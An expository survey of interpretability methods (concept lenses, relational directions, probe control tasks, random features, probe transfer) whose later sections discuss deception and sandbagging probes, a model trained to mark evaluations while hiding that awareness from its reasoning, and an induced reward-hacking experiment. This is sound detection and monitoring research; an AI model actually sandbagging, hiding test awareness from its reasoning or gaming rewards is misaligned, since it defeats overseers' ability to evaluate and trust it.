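Here, "concept lens" means a matrix made from the weights of attention heads that copy the meanings of words, though people sometimes use the term for any method that finds a concept in a hidden state. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified these heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. The concept lens uses only a few dozen heads to extract one kind of information from the state, while the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens approximate everything that happens between one layer and the output.

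### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings

Language models often have to repeat something from earlier in a text. After "I hear the cardinals! I hear the", a likely next word is "cardinals", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into "card" and "inals". A model can copy the word one token at a time, using attention heads that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described in 2021. At the second "the", such a head attends to "card", the token that followed the first "the", and raises the probability that "card" comes next. Feucht and colleagues call these token induction heads. They suspected that other heads, which they call concept induction heads, copy the meaning of the whole word, and that later layers turn it back into tokens.

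If a head carries the whole word, it should help predict "inals" as well as "card". To test this, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts consisting of random tokens, a multi-token name, a line break, the same random tokens again and the name's first token. In a second version, they replaced everything before the line break with other random tokens, leaving no name to copy. They then took one head's output at the last random token of the first version and put it in the same place in the second, a technique called activation patching. A head's concept copying score is the resulting rise in the probability of the name's second token, averaged over 1,024 names.

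The token copying score replaces the name with random tokens and measures how much the probability of the first random token rises. A head that copies single tokens scores high whether or not the tokens mean anything.

Feucht and colleagues scored every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Few heads ranked high on both scores. Concept heads were mostly in the early middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When it was about to copy the word, its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads attended to "ane", the last token, where earlier studies had found that models collect a word's meaning.

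A single head has a small effect. Llama-2-7b's strongest concept head raises the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, and the next strongest by about a tenth of that, so the ranking further down depends on tiny differences. The heads matter more as a group, as Feucht and colleagues showed by replacing the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with their averages over 1,024 documents. Without its concept heads, Llama-2-7b became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. Without its token heads, it failed at copying nonsense but could still translate. It also paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly, for example changing "in many cases" to "many times".

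In another experiment in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt that translates a Spanish word into Italian and patched them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When the Spanish word was "niño" (child), the model gave the Chinese word for "child". Patching worked best with about 80 heads, when the model produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word almost 40% of the time, close to its normal accuracy in translating from Japanese to Chinese.

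The two kinds of head are harder to separate in Pythia and OLMo-2. Removing token heads from Pythia also damaged translation, and removing concept heads from OLMo-2 damaged the copying of nonsense. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of copying may still be partly fused.

### From the heads' weights to a lens

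The matrix that an attention head applies before averaging over positions is its value matrix V, and the one it applies afterwards is its output matrix O. If the head gives all its attention to one position with state h, it adds OVh to the residual stream. Llama-2-7b's hidden states have 4,096 entries, but each head works with only 128, so OV discards most of h and keeps what this head would copy. To read what all the concept heads would copy, Feucht and colleagues add up their matrices:

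L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀.

The concept lens multiplies the hidden state by L and then applies the logit lens:

p = softmax(U · norm(Lh)).

Like a transport map, the lens reads each token along a fixed direction, Lᵀu, where u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. But L is the same for every layer. The 80 strongest token heads give a second matrix, the token lens.

The project page for *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* illustrates the concept lens with the word "cardinals". The lens reads the hidden state at the token "inals" after every layer of Llama-2-7b. Depending on the prompt, it returns words about sports, Catholicism or birds. The embedding of "inals" is the same in all three prompts, so the difference must come from the context.

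A simplified version of this state shows how the concept lens and the token lens can return different words. Suppose h = (2, 3), where the first entry stands for the meaning "bird" and the second for the spelling "inals". The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "birds" and (0, 1) for "inals", so the logit lens scores them 2 and 3 and ranks "inals" first. Suppose also that there are two concept heads, one mapping any state (x, y) to (x, 0) and the other mapping it to (x, 0.2y). Their outputs for h add up to (4, 0.6), so the concept lens returns "birds". If the token heads' outputs add up to (0.2x, 2y), the token lens gives (0.4, 6) and returns "inals".

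The method makes two approximations. The 80 heads are in different layers, but the lens applies all of them to a state from one layer. If they were all in that layer, Lh would be the sum of what they write when they attend only to this position, except that Lh omits the normalisation before the attention layer. Because the heads are in different layers, no part of the model computes Lh. Feucht and colleagues defend the sum by noting that it worked well in earlier research, possibly because states in the middle layers are largely interchangeable.

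The other approximation is decoding with the unembedding U. Later layers use the output of concept heads in the early middle layers, so U may not decode that output correctly. The logit lens has the same weakness at early layers. A transport map between L and U could correct for this, but it would introduce its own approximations.

### Vector arithmetic

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vectors their word2vec method assigns to words support a kind of arithmetic. For example, king − man + woman is close to queen. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested whether the hidden states of Llama-2-7b do the same. They placed each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took the hidden state at the word's last token. For the words Athens, Greece and China, they then calculated

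L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

and checked whether L·Beijing was the nearest vector among all the words in the task. They compared the concept lens, the token lens, the sum of the matrices of all the model's heads, and the raw states.

Raw states can fail because they contain information that has nothing to do with the analogy, such as a word's first letter. In a toy example, the first entry of each state identifies the country, the second indicates whether the word is a capital, and the third gives the position of its first letter in the alphabet. Athens is (0, 1, 1), Greece (0, 0, 7), China (2, 0, 3) and Beijing (2, 1, 2). Athens − Greece + China gives (2, 1, −3), which is 5 away from Beijing but only 4.5 away from Athens. Without the third entry, the result is (2, 1), which matches Beijing exactly.

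For semantic analogies such as capitals, vector arithmetic was 80% accurate with the concept lens and 47% accurate with raw states. On capitals, the arithmetic matched the model's own accuracy with five examples in its prompt. The token lens worked better for changes in spelling. The project page for *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* reports about 80% accuracy for analogies like "code is to coding as dance is to dancing", compared with about 30% for raw states. Both lenses worked for plural nouns, but only the token lens worked for plural verbs, possibly because a verb's ending has more to do with agreement than with meaning.

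Comparing the selected heads with all heads tests whether the selection helps. Across the 14 tasks from Mikolov and colleagues, the selected heads usually did better, except at forming adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. Random sets of 80 heads from the same layers would make a stricter comparison, since the sum of all the heads has many more terms. The reported accuracies are somewhat optimistic for every method because they come from the best layer.

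Some relations can't form parallelograms. For opposites, possible − impossible would have to equal impossible − possible, which is true only if the two words have the same vector. Relations in which many words share one answer, such as a word and its first letter, also fit the pattern badly. Other relations may fail because they are too complex for the model to encode directly in the word's hidden state, as Feucht and colleagues suggest for the link between a national park and its state.

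Neither lens projects the state onto a subspace, although the paper's title refers to subspaces. One head's matrix has a rank of at most 128, so 32 heads are enough to fill 4,096 dimensions, and Feucht and colleagues confirmed that the sum of 80 heads' matrices has full rank. A matrix of full rank has an inverse, so an unpenalised linear probe could in principle recover from Lh everything it could recover from h. The lens improves the arithmetic by shrinking some differences between words and enlarging others. In the "cardinals" example, the value for spelling fell from 3 to 0.6 rather than to zero.

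Feucht and colleagues then kept only the strongest directions of each matrix and set the rest to zero. With 256 directions, a sixteenth of the total, the arithmetic worked about as well as before, so these tasks need only a small subspace. Accuracy didn't improve, so the discarded directions had apparently been harmless.

### Directions obtained by inverting a relation

In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) look for a direction for a concept such as "located in France". They start from the relation "is located in the country of", which maps a subject (Paris) to an object (France), whereas an ordinary probe would learn the direction from the hidden states of cities inside and outside France.

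They build on a 2023 finding by Hernandez and colleagues that, for many relations, a linear map approximates how a model gets from the subject to the object:

o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the hidden state at the subject's last token and o is the object's. W is the average Jacobian over a set of prompts. Unlike the matrix in the Jacobian lens, it describes a single relation. For Llama2-7b, Chanin and colleagues take s from layer 17 and o from layer 21, and use 20 prompts per relation.

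They then run the map backwards, from the object to the subject state that would produce it. The direction for "located in France" is the average of

v = W†(o − b)

over prompts with the answer "France", scaled to length one. W† is a low-rank pseudo-inverse, which reverses only the strongest 192 of W's 4,096 directions. To classify a new city, they compute v·s for every country and choose the highest score.

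The low rank is important because inverting a weak direction magnifies noise. Suppose W doubles the first entry of the subject's state and multiplies the second by 0.01, b is zero, and the object's state is (4, 0.1). The full inverse gives (2, 10), where the larger entry is the one that has little effect on W's output. Inverting only the stronger direction gives (2, 0). In Llama2-7b, performance peaked at a rank of about 200 and was much worse at full rank.

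Chanin and colleagues compared their directions with a linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between classes, and with the average hidden state for each object. They also tested whether the directions can change the model's answer. For a prompt about Paris, they subtracted the direction for France at every layer and added the direction for Germany. They counted the swap as successful if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table gives averages over relations.

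| Method | Llama2-7b, accuracy | Llama2-7b, successful swaps | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT-J, successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted relation | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Inverted relation, final layer and first object token only | 74% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| Support vector machine | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average hidden state | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The inverted relation's advantage in accuracy is less secure than it looks in the table. In Llama2-7b, its lead over the support vector machine is 8 percentage points when every relation counts equally, but falls to between 2 and 4, depending on how the data are split, when every test example counts equally. The smaller lead is still statistically significant in all five splits. In GPT-J, the inverted relation was significantly better in one split and significantly worse in another. Its advantage therefore seems to lie mainly in relations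 with few examples, where a probe has little to learn from and a map shared by all the objects should help most.

The ordinary probes were also at a disadvantage. Chanin and colleagues fitted the support vector machine without a constant, and the averages keep the component that all subjects share. Hidden states are rarely centred on zero, so both choices can lower accuracy. Comparing against logistic regression with a constant, or against centred class means, would show more clearly what inverting the relation adds. The inversion method's lead in successful swaps is larger than its lead in accuracy, and was significant for both models in every split.

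One result puzzled Chanin and colleagues. When they estimated the map from a single example, accuracy was 31% if the example had the same object as the direction they wanted and 69% if it had a different one. The formula suggests an explanation. With one example (s₀, o₀), b equals o₀ − Ws₀, so

v = W†(o − o₀) + W†Ws₀.

If the object is the same, the first term almost vanishes, leaving the example's own state reduced to the directions that W† reverses. This remainder contains little that separates France from other countries. The first term supplies that contrast when the object is different.

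### What comes from the weights and what from data

Both methods produce mixed directions, which depend on both the model's weights and data. In the concept lens, every number in Lᵀu comes from the model's weights rather than from a fit to labelled states. But the choice of which 80 of the model's 1,024 heads enter the sum depends on data. The ranking of the heads depends on the names in the test prompts, and the decision to keep 80 depends on the translation experiment. Selecting heads this way is a coarse form of training, though it leaves less room for overfitting than adjusting thousands of weights. The gains on analogies are more convincing because the heads were not chosen for analogies.

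A head gets a high copying score if it helps to predict the second token of a name. Calling it a "concept" head assumes that it copies meaning, an inference that the translation experiments support. The score may also select heads that have other roles. In both Llama models, the strongest concept head is also by far the strongest "function vector" head. Function vector heads carry information about the task, such as which language to translate into. The concept lens includes this head, so some of its output could reflect the task.

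Linear relational concepts depend more heavily on data. W comes from the model's own computation, but someone has to sort the prompts by relation and object, much as they would for a probe. Chanin and colleagues also remove every prompt that the model answers incorrectly, so their reported accuracy applies only to the remaining prompts. They acknowledge that some of the correct answers may be guesses. GPT-J gives Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood, so a correct answer about a real Eastwood doesn't prove that the hidden state contains the fact.

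### Other models and concepts that aren't words

The readings of "cardinals" and the vector arithmetic come only from Llama-2-7b. Feucht and colleagues found concept heads in three other models, but the separation was weaker in Pythia and OLMo-2, so the two lenses may not differ as clearly there. Chanin and colleagues used Llama2-7b and GPT-J. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 8 billion parameters. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) covers six models and several similar tasks, including antonyms and capitals. Tokens that hold questions, answers and separators formed distinct clusters in small subspaces of the hidden states. This makes it more plausible that other models have task-related subspaces, but the paper doesn't test whether concept heads write to them.

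It is also unclear how to extend the concept lens beyond words and names. A property such as dishonesty or harmful intent belongs to a whole passage and has no second token whose probability could rise, so the copying score doesn't apply. A researcher would need another behavioural test to select the heads, and the lens's output would still be single tokens. Linear relational concepts cover somewhat more, since the dataset includes commonsense associations and social biases as well as facts. But they require a subject, a relation and an object, and they depend on the information being in the subject's hidden state. If attention moves the answer directly to the position where the model predicts it, the subject's state may never contain the concept.

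## What an accurate reading shows about the model

Researchers often infer from a probe's accuracy that the model represents a property, such as truth. They show that a linear probe predicts the property on held-out examples, then argue that it could do so only if the model had formed a linear representation of the property.

A held-out test can show that a probe reads a property accurately from a model's hidden states, but showing that the model worked out that property takes further evidence. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so they carry information about the text whether or not the model has done anything useful with it. For example, if a model only counted how often each word occurs and stored the counts in a long vector, a linear probe on that vector could learn to pick out texts about France from words such as "Paris" and "Provence", although the model would have worked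 out nothing about France. An accurate reading is evidence about the model only to the extent that the probe couldn't have worked out the property itself and that a probe on a cruder encoding of the text would have been less accurate.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe reads a word's hidden state and chooses one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". The hidden states came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer.

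For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned a random tag to each distinct word and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If "dog" is assigned "verb" and "ran" is assigned "number", those are the correct answers in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can't infer a word's tag from grammar or from the tags of other words. It can succeed only by recognising each word from its hidden state and memorising the tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

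| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP and the linear probe are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP can also learn nearly any arbitrary assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a second task, finding the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically, an MLP was 92.3% accurate on the real structure and 93.0% on a random one. Shrinking the hidden layer, training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights could each raise selectivity with little loss of tagging accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the input during training, was the most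 popular remedy at the time but did not reliably help.

Linear probes memorise too, as the 71.2% shows. A few frequent words make up a large part of English text, so a probe that memorises only their tags is right much of the time.

Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model, such as which layer better represents parts of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in the first layer, so a probe there can gain more accuracy by memorising which words are usually nouns.

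The same comparison shows a weakness in the method, which is that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. With the same kind of probe, control accuracy was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% (96.6 minus 31.4) on the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy depends on the probe alone. The study developed a probe based on prompting, which ranked as the least selective of those compared on control tasks, but the study's other experiments contradicted that ranking.

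*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best solution to the control task is to look up the word's tag in the training data and guess the most frequent tag if the word isn't there, which requires no learned parameters. The control task therefore rewards a probe for ignoring context, even though the real task sometimes requires using it. No level of selectivity proves that the model represents the property, though low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a result.

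Control tasks of this kind don't carry over directly to truth or deception, which are properties of whole texts. Researchers often shuffle the training labels instead, but this is a weaker test. A probe trained on random yes-or-no labels will be right about half the time on test texts that don't resemble the training texts, however much it has memorised. Shuffling can therefore reveal mistakes in the procedure but not a probe's capacity to memorise. A closer equivalent would be to give each scenario in a deception dataset a random label and put examples of every scenario in both the training and test sets. A probe that did well on this control could recognise scenarios, so its accuracy on the real labels might come from remembering which scenarios tend to involve deception.

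### Why random features are linearly readable

A researcher can also keep the labels and replace the network with an untrained one. Alain and Bengio found that probes did well on the random layers of a small image classifier. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why we should expect this of any sufficiently wide network.

A linear probe's high accuracy may mean only that the hidden state has many entries. Suppose the probe is meant to read a property z, such as the horizontal position of an object in a picture. An untrained network applies nonlinear functions with random weights, which produces features such as cos(3.1z + 0.4) and cos(−1.7z + 2.2). None of these equals z, but the probe computes a weighted sum of them, and a sum of many such features can come as close as one likes to any sufficiently smooth function of the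 input, including z. Kutluozen and colleagues state this as a theorem, which follows from a 2007 result by Rahimi and Recht: for any tolerated error, an accurate linear reading almost certainly exists once there are enough random features.

How many features this takes depends on how complicated the property is as a function of the input. An object's position is a simple function. The truth of "Lyon is in France" depends on facts that the sentence doesn't contain and that an untrained network hasn't learned. A probe on that network's hidden states would have to learn the geography from the labels, which wouldn't help with cities missing from the training set. The random-feature argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a probe for a text's topic than to a probe for truth that works on new subjects.

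Kutluozen and colleagues want to distinguish a network in which z dominates the hidden state from one in which z is merely one of many things that a probe can extract. They call the former a linear world model and write it as

h = Wz + μ + ε,

where z holds the values of one or more properties, μ is a constant, and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with z and small compared with Wz. They propose three tests.

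Reverse predictivity measures how well the property predicts the hidden state, the opposite direction from a probe. It is the share of the state's total variance that a linear function of z explains (R²). Spectral concentration applies the same measure to each of the top principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, and averages the results. It uses as many components as there are independent properties. The last test fits a probe under one set of conditions and applies it under another.

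The first two tests can disagree with an ordinary probe. For example, let z be −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and let the hidden state be (z, 3z² − 2), so the three possible states are (−1, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 1). A probe with w = (1, 0) recovers z with an R² of 1. In the reverse direction, z predicts the first entry perfectly, but the second is uncorrelated with z, so the best linear prediction for it is always its mean, 0. The first entry has a variance of 2/3 and the second a variance of 2, so reverse predictivity is (2/3)/(2/3 + 2) = 0.25. The direction of greatest variance is the second entry, so spectral concentration is 0. If the first entry were 3z instead of z, its variance would be 6 and the two scores would rise to 0.75 and 1, while the ordinary probe's R² would still be 1.

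Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they knew the answer. They drew two random numbers, z, passed them through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the result to a small nonlinear network. They left some networks with their random weights and trained others to output z through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

At a width of about 100, an ordinary linear probe could already recover z almost perfectly from both the random and the trained networks. Reverse predictivity separated the two at every width, and stayed near 0.2 for wide random networks. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay and 0.78 for those trained without it, although z was perfectly readable from both. Weight decay makes a difference because reading z from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so penalising large weights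 pushes z into the directions along which the states vary most. The out-of-distribution test was less useful for wide networks, because the random ones eventually did almost as well as the trained ones.

### Image models between the two extremes

Real models fell between the simulation's extremes. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, with four people and two animals in known positions. They passed the scenes to DINOv3-B/16, a pretrained image model whose hidden states have 768 entries. A linear probe recovered the twelve coordinates with an average R² of 0.88. On an untrained copy of the network, the average was 0.33, which rose to 0.66 when they tuned the probe's penalty. Without the pretrained model for comparison, someone might have taken 0.66 as evidence that the untrained network represents positions.

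Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. Its maximum possible value is usually below 1, because twelve coordinates cannot explain more variance than the twelve strongest directions contain. In one of the two styles, the pretrained model reached 35% of its maximum and the untrained one 5%. When the researchers fitted a probe on one style and applied it to the other, the correlation between reading and position fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The directions transferred, but the scale of the readings did not. Without recalibration, R² fell as low as −58.8, far worse than always guessing the average position.

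Photographs of faces gave similar results, with pretrained models reaching 28–36% of their maximum and untrained ones 7–11%. But on two standard benchmarks, dSprites and MPI3D, probes were more accurate on the pretrained model, while reverse predictivity was higher for the untrained one, whose states varied along only a few directions. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models gave more accurate readings, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of their variance. So a property can be easier to read from the hidden state without being more prominent in it.

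These tests can show that a set of properties doesn't linearly explain most of the hidden state, but they can't show that the model represents those properties. They use only the values of z, so another property that always varied together with z would get the same scores. Curved encodings also score low. In the example, the state (z, 3z² − 2) depends only on z, but its reverse predictivity is 0.25. The circle in which GPT-2 arranges the days of the week would score lower for the same reason if it were predicted from the number of the day.

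Low scores are even harder to interpret for a language model, because its hidden state has to represent many things at once. Suppose a hidden state stores 1,000 independent features along perpendicular directions, each with variance 1. Each feature then explains 0.1% of the variance, which is the most any single feature can explain, so each reaches 100% of the maximum. If the variance of one feature rises to 100, the maximum rises to 9.1% and every other feature reaches only 1% of it, although the model still stores them all perfectly linearly. Language models have a few directions with very large variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures underrate features with low variance, and they have not yet applied the tests to language models. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the model is a simpler and more direct response to the random-feature argument.

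### Transfer to new data

Even if a probe's accuracy is due to the trained model, the probe may be reading something other than the labelled property. Testing it on data from a different source can reveal this.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a logistic-regression probe to Llama 3.1 8B's layer 15 hidden states, averaged over each of its responses in role-playing scenarios. GPT-4o had labelled the responses honest or deceptive. On three other deception datasets, the probe's AUC was 0.874 for *Insider Trading Confirm*, 0.706 for *Insider Trading Report* and 0.606 for *Sandbagging*, a term for deliberately performing below one's ability. Probes fitted to labelled examples from those three datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive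 responses in every dataset, but the direction learned from role-play often did not capture it.

The role-play data could have supported a better direction. Yoo and Skapars took the 100 strongest principal components of the role-play states and searched for a small subset on which a probe would transfer well. They used labels from the new datasets to choose the components, but fitted the probe's weights only to role-play. AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on *Insider Trading Report* with about 15 components, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on *Sandbagging* with about 14. These figures are upper bounds, since someone monitoring for a new kind of deception wouldn't have labels for choosing the components.

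The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full hidden state. The components that best separated honest from deceptive responses in *Sandbagging* gave an AUC below 0.5 when the weights came from role-play. Some of these components probably shift one way for deceptive responses in role-play and the other way in *Sandbagging*, much as true statements about "larger than" and "smaller than" differed from false ones in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B.

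To choose components without the new labels, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the role-play responses with the highest and lowest values on each component. The language model described the contrast between them and rated how well that contrast would generalise. A probe on the 19 components with the highest ratings scored 0.881 on *Insider Trading Report* but only 0.662 on *Sandbagging*. Human-readable descriptions can therefore help remove features specific to one dataset, though how much they help varies widely. All these results come from one layer of one model and one source of training data.

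Probes for grammaticality are less accurate but transfer much more broadly. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used the difference of class means as the direction and read the last layer at the final punctuation mark. They fitted the probe to example sentences from the linguistics literature and tested it on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, each of which covers one kind of contrast, such as "these dogs like to jump" against "these dogs likes to jump".

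Li and Kim count a probe as successful on a dataset if it is significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the datasets in the smallest model to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. This criterion is lenient, and even in the five models with the strongest results, the English probes were on average only 66.6% accurate. Probes also succeeded on kinds of error they weren't fitted to. When the researchers fitted probes to one BLiMP dataset at a time and excluded tests on the same grammatical phenomenon, the success rate fell by only about two percentage points on average.

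Li and Kim then tested several rival explanations. One was that a probe might be reading probability, since grammatical sentences are usually more probable. They fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe reading probability would learn the wrong sign. Mean accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

A probe might also respond to anything that makes a sentence sound odd. Across models, 55.9% of the probes fitted to one grammatical contrast succeeded on another, but only 11.2% succeeded on datasets about properties such as plausibility, truth or how easy a sentence is to imagine. To remove what the two kinds of direction had in common, Li and Kim subtracted from the grammar direction θ its projection onto a direction φ for these other properties:

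θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²)φ.

Subtracting from θ = (3, 4) its component along φ = (1, 0) leaves θ′ = (0, 4). Probes corrected this way did about as well as the originals. When φ was instead the average of other grammar directions, the corrected probes could no longer identify grammatical sentences, so the subtraction could remove the relevant signal.

How well probes transferred across languages depended on the model. Li and Kim fitted probes to English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. In the Llama models, the success rate was only slightly lower than for probes fitted to the language being tested. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, it dropped sharply.

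The grammar probes are too inaccurate to use as a grammar checker, but they are better evidence of a general representation than the deception probe because they held up in tests of specific alternative explanations. Their comparison with shuffled labels doesn't answer the random-feature argument, though. If an untrained network's features happened to separate the sentences, a probe on them would also beat shuffled labels. Training probes on untrained copies of the 25 models would provide the missing comparison.

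If a direction fails to transfer, it doesn't capture the property in general, but another direction in the model might. Yoo and Skapars found better directions in the same hidden states.

### A probe and a lens on the same task

A lens takes its directions from the model's weights, so it can't pick up accidental features of a labelled dataset the way a probe can. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the same labels to find out whether either could detect that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it.

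Nobody normally knows whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test. To obtain a label for this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and in 14.8% of answers to WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate to below 1% on every dataset they tried. The sign is an imperfect label because it mostly follows cues such as the format of an exam question, not suspicions about a user's intentions.

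The researchers built ten probes and 22 lens readings on the original Qwen model, so that none could depend on the meaning of the section sign. They then applied them to the trained model's hidden states before the sign appeared. Four of the probes were differences of means between contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The other six were built from the original model's reasoning, in which another language model had labelled sentences that mention being tested.

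They turned the Jacobian lens into a detector by adding up the probabilities it gave to a list of words about evaluation and taking the logarithm of the sum. One version used the word list from Gurnee and colleagues. Another used a longer list and subtracted the corresponding score for words about deployment. The table gives the AUC just before the model starts to reason, where both approaches worked best.

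| Dataset | Contrasting prompts (16 pairs) | Best probe, from labelled reasoning | Lens, Gurnee and colleagues' words | Lens, longer lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The lens with the longer lists has the highest median, but the comparison doesn't show that lenses are better than probes. Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of the 22 lens readings and the best of the ten probes by their results on these same labels. Both medians are therefore somewhat inflated, and the lens had more chances to score well by luck. The readings in the first and third columns of figures were taken from earlier work without such a choice, and their medians are close to chance.

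The results on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, are also unreliable. BBH prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the section sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a method could score well just by separating the two kinds of prompt. Without BBH, the medians are 0.477, 0.527, 0.519 and 0.657. None of the four columns is clearly better than guessing on Triggers.

The difference between the two lens columns shows how much the score depends on the choice of words. When each list has one word, the score is, apart from normalisation, a reading along the difference between the two words' J-lens vectors, so replacing either word changes the direction.

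With longer word lists, the most probable words dominate the total, and one ambiguous word can reverse the result. Suppose the lens gives "benchmark" a probability of 0.001 on a test prompt and 0.0001 on a question about a blood test, so the test prompt scores higher. If the list also includes "test", with a probability of 0.01 on the test prompt and 0.02 on the medical question, the totals become 0.011 and 0.0201, and the medical question scores higher.

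A lens needs no labelled examples to obtain its directions, but someone still has to decide which words stand for the property. If they choose the list of words that agrees best with the labels, they are also fitting the lens to the labels, though with far fewer options than a probe has. To measure the lens's performance fairly, they would have to choose the words in advance or on separate data. Donnelly and colleagues took this precaution with the layers, averaging the lens over a range that Gurnee and colleagues had identified.

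The hidden states may still contain the information despite the weak results. The probes were fitted to the original model, then applied to one whose training had changed how it expresses recognition of a test. That training also discouraged the model from putting this recognition into words, so a lens that scores words may no longer detect it. The label also doesn't record when the recognition happened, so some readings may have been taken too early. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the probes' scores on WildChat and Triggers fell to near chance later in the reasoning. Fitting a probe directly to the section sign would help show how much a linear reading could recover, although the probe could also learn to predict the sign itself.

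### When the output already gives the answer

An accurate probe that reads something real can still be useless if the same information is visible in what the model writes. A small experiment illustrates this with reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in training by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated.

The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, to solve arithmetic problems. The program that checked the answers had a deliberate bug that made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model didn't learn to exploit this bug on its own. The experimenter then put the wrong number in the prompt as the answer from a previous attempt, added an example in which copying the previous answer was the solution, and made the problems longer. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the number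 every time.

A logistic-regression probe on the average hidden state of each answer separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998. The training and test sets contained different prompts, and a probe fitted to shuffled labels scored only 0.54, which rules out memorisation and a mistake in the procedure. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every copied answer without using the hidden states. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98, because adding all the numbers produces a larger total than subtracting some of them.

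The probe would have been more useful if it had worked before the model answered, but at the last token of the prompt its AUC was 0.565, close to chance. It scored 0.996 on the first few tokens of the answer, but that was too late to serve as an early warning because a copied answer was only a few tokens long and those tokens already contained the number.

The experimenter then tried to produce a hack that would be harder to see in the output by accepting only answers with several lines of working. The model learned to do the arithmetic instead of writing plausible steps and ending with the copied number, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiment therefore never tested the probe on a hidden hack. It also used only one small model and a single run of each version, so it doesn't rule out that larger models would learn to disguise their hacks.

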